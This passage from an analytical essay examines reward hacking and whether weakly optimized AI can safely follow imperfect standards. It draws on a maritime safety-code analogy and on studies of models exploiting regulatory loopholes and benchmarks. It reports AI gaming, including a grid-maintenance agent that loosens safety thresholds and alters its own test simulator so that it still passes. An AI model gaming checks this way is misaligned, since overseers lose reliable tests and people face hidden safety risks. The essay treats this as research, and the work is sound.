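A limit on how much more common any behaviour can become therefore supports the third premise directly. A limit on chi-squared divergence supports a weaker version, which requires harm to have finite variance. A limit on KL divergence gives little protection against rare disasters. If the sizes of disasters are heavy-tailed, the construction in *Catastrophic Goodhart* applies to harm as well as to scores, so expected harm can be arbitrarily large at any KL divergence above zero. Limits on training steps or network size don't support the premise at all.

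The starting model also has to be safe. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B to score well under simulated regulations. Thirty-two of the simulations used real rules from which the researchers had removed later amendments. Without being asked to look for loopholes, the trained model found strategies that matched 61 per cent of the missing amendments. But sampling many answers from the model before this training matched 54 per cent. The starting model already proposed many loopholes, so a trained model that stayed close to it could still exploit them.

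Liu and colleagues also tested restraints on training under three of the regulations. Without restraints, the model rediscovered 70 per cent of the amendments. A KL penalty made only a marginal difference, and the most effective restraint, making the model's answers less varied, reduced the figure to 57 per cent. The test was small. Its results count against penalizing distance from an untrained language model, but nobody tried penalizing distance from a safe human baseline, such as the conduct of law-abiding firms.

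### Two theorems on strong and weak optimizers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) gives a more formal version of the case for a weak optimizer. It studies objectives that reward outcomes, as opposed to objectives that judge actions directly. Outcomes in its model can be whole sequences of observations, so the model covers a score computed from a ship's recorded track, even though a safety code seems to judge actions directly because it requires a ship to turn.

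In one example, a utility company has an AI agent maintain the software that runs its power grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensor readings, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes. Both changes raise the score and increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would probably never get such changes accepted.

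Their Theorem 1 concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed reward. It sets a minimum on the information that the reward must contain about the true goal if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

I(G; S) ≥ (1/a) · d(v‖e).

I(G; S) is the mutual information between goal and score, in bits. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and the attainability a is the largest of these chances. The safety threshold is v, and e is the average true value that results from optimizing a reward unrelated to the goal, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The last term, d(v‖e), is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and e.

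The factor 1/a comes from the need for contingency plans. Any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to specify others. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the designer must list about a million safe ones.

Marklund and colleagues think the required information is prohibitive, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. That estimate depends on their judgment about the inputs, which the theorem doesn't supply. With v = 0.5, e = 0.01 and a = one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, the length of a short book. If a is 0.5 instead, the minimum is less than five bits. Meeting the bound is also necessary but not sufficient, so a reward that contains enough information may still be unsafe.

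The theorem relies on several independence assumptions that fit a safety code poorly:

- The values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that it is safe to pass another ship at 1 mile reveals nothing about passing at 1.01 miles. Theorem 2 relaxes this by grouping outcomes that have equal value. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may not help, because similar outcomes may all be unattainable together. But a ship can nearly always find some safe way to pass astern, which would make that group highly attainable.
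- The true value of outcomes is independent of what the environment makes possible. At sea the two are related, since a narrow strait limits a ship's choices and also makes many of them dangerous.
- Given the true goal, the reward contains no further information about the environment. Drafters who learned from accidents put a great deal of such information into their clauses. This assumption becomes more realistic when new technology gives ships options the drafters never saw.

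The theorem therefore specifies how much information a safety code must provide: enough to identify safe conduct in every situation that a very capable system could exploit. It doesn't show that a good code must fail under strong optimization.

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns weak optimization. They start from the best policies an agent could choose without any information about the environment or the goal, and apply a KL penalty with pressure λ. If some of these policies may be truly better than others, then any information budget, however small, allows a reward that improves on the starting value at some pressure above zero.

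The proof builds the reward from the true goal. It multiplies the true reward by a small number η and adds independent noise. As λ rises from zero, expected G initially grows at a rate of

η · E[Var(G)],

where the variance is taken over the starting policies. The rate is positive if those policies differ in true value, so a small enough pressure must help.

The theorem proves that a suitable reward exists, but not that any given standard is suitable. Drafters can't build a code by adding noise to a formula for the true goal, because they don't have the formula. A real code's errors may also depend on G, and if S and G covary negatively in baseline practice, even the slightest pressure does harm. The theorem also doesn't establish how much pressure is safe or how much it gains. The starting value is low too, since Marklund and colleagues compare it to deploying a randomly initialised network,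 which would perform well below a trained crew.

A pessimistic existence result needs the same caution. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a nearly perfect measure can still lead to catastrophe under unlimited optimization. In the example, a railway junction has four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. An agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, and one such error among them is enough for a catastrophe.

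The example can also be used to compare weak optimizers. If the agent starts by choosing settings at random, any optimization lowers the expected value. Suppose it starts from signallers who choose the first three settings 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time and cause a crash once in a million:

| λ | Rate of crashes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.88 |
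| 100 | 1 in 24 | 0.86 |
| 150 | 87% | 0.12 |

Gentle optimization now helps, even though the agent's values are catastrophic. But at λ = 100, one train movement in 24 ends in a crash, even though the expected value is still far above the signallers'. A company has to limit serious harm separately from average performance.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic measures exist, without estimating how likely training is to produce one. Neither their theorems nor Theorem 3 can replace evidence about a particular standard.

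### Revising the standard after each exploit

A trade could accept that some exploits will get through and add a clause after each one. Whether this works depends on how fast exploits appear and how long it takes to add a clause. If one new exploit appears each month during training and a clause takes five years, about 60 exploits are open at any time. The industrial revisions described earlier took about three to 17 years.

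Liu and colleagues tested a much faster process for 100 training rounds under five regulations. After every round, their system wrote a patch for each successful loophole and added it to the rules. Scores peaked early in most cases, but the number of loopholes kept growing to the end. Many patches addressed only the wording of an exploit, and the model learned to satisfy the new wording while using the same underlying mechanism.

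One of the simulated laws was the Hatch–Waxman Act, which governs competition from generic medicines in the United States. The first patch in that run matched a reform Congress enacted in 2003, and the next ones matched a restriction the Supreme Court established in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026. A single training run covered more than two decades of reform. The model may well have read about these reforms before training, so this doesn't prove it could find unknown loopholes as quickly. A language model also simulated the consequences, which real regulators would have had to observe.

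Fast revision works better when the test is well built. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for exploits in tests of AI agents and then patches them. Nearly every patch stopped the original exploit, but only four cut the overall rate of successful exploitation by more than half. On four tests that the system patched repeatedly, the rate fell in each of three rounds. The tests that stayed secure had isolated environments, fixed scoring rules and strictly formatted answers, all of which are missing from a clause that depends on a mariner's judgment.

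A trade could also look for exploits before deployment. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses one language model to attack a verifier, another to patch it, and a third to check that an honest solution still passes. The last check would matter for ships too, since a clause that blocks an exploit might also forbid a good emergency manoeuvre.

Some exploits can be fixed without a new clause. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward, which require changing what the agent is rewarded for, from gaps in the environment, which require bug fixes or firmer constraints. If a ship can edit its own position broadcasts, the company can remove that access in a day, but if the crossing rule rewards turning at the last moment, the trade has to change the rule or its numerical interpretation.

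A developer can change that interpretation overnight without waiting for the IMO. But a developer who does this after every bad result is again tuning a reward by trial and error, which anchoring was meant to avoid. The alternative is to slow the optimizer by freezing the policy until the trade has reviewed its behaviour and revised the standard.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest how to organise such reviews. In every round, they collected new comparisons from the latest policy and retrained the proxy. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked better than using only the newest. Overoptimization decreased, but the gains shrank after three rounds and some remained after four. For a safety code, this would mean keeping the old clauses, adding evidence from the latest ships, and restarting each training run from ordinary seamanship. However, a shipping company may have to wait for an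 accident to get the kind of reliable judgment that the experiments had in every round.

### What weakness costs

Keeping an optimizer weak also has victims if a stronger one would have prevented accidents. Suppose crews sink ten vessels per million crossings, and a weak autopilot reduces this to eight. Harder optimization would reduce it to four if the standard stays faithful but raise it to 100 if it doesn't. If p is the probability that the standard fails, harder optimization is better on average only when

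4 · (1 − p) + 100 · p < 8,

or when p is below about 4 per cent. The company would need to be about 96 per cent sure that the standard holds. If failure raised the figure only to 12, it could optimize harder whenever it thought success more likely than failure. The case for weakness therefore depends on how bad failure would be, as well as how likely it is.

Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting capability also limits value. They suggest updating the reward as the designer watches the agent act, answers its questions and gives feedback. This could make stronger optimization acceptable if the designer can recognise harm in time.

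Competition makes restraint harder to sustain. Best-of-four sampling reaches an average rank of 0.80 by S, while a competitor who takes the best of 1,000 reaches 0.999. If customers and insurers see only S, the restrained company looks worse even when its ships are safer. It may lose business to a less cautious competitor, and fewer crossings would then benefit from its restraint. A standard that limited optimization would remove this disadvantage, but an inspector would have to verify how many candidates each company had tried. Where someone can measure G, a requirement to publish independent measurements of it would be easier to enforce.

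### Weak by design and weak by inability

A system can be weak because its designer limited how far it may depart from baseline practice, or because it isn't capable enough to find ways to exploit the standard. Both kinds of system may behave well in a test, but the second kind of weakness ends when the company replaces the model with a more capable one.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026) reports that Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never used the hidden solution in its Wordle games, while GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. A developer who tested only Kimi K2.5 might have concluded that the game was secure, then switched to another model and seen it exploit the same rules. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026) reports that new kinds of exploit appear with every generation of models.

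Small models can find exploits too. Liu and colleagues repeated their training with Qwen3.5 models of 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each rediscovered about 52 per cent of the missing amendments, so using the smaller model would have given a developer no extra protection.

Maier and colleagues propose limiting optimization by stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity. A capacity limit protects only as long as the company keeps to it, and a fixed number of training steps may take a more capable network much further from baseline practice. A developer can also limit how much more common any behaviour may become than it is among recorded crews, and this limit can stay the same when the model changes. The developer still has to verify that the new model respects the limit, since a model that imitates the crews less accurately, or has new tools, may exceed it.
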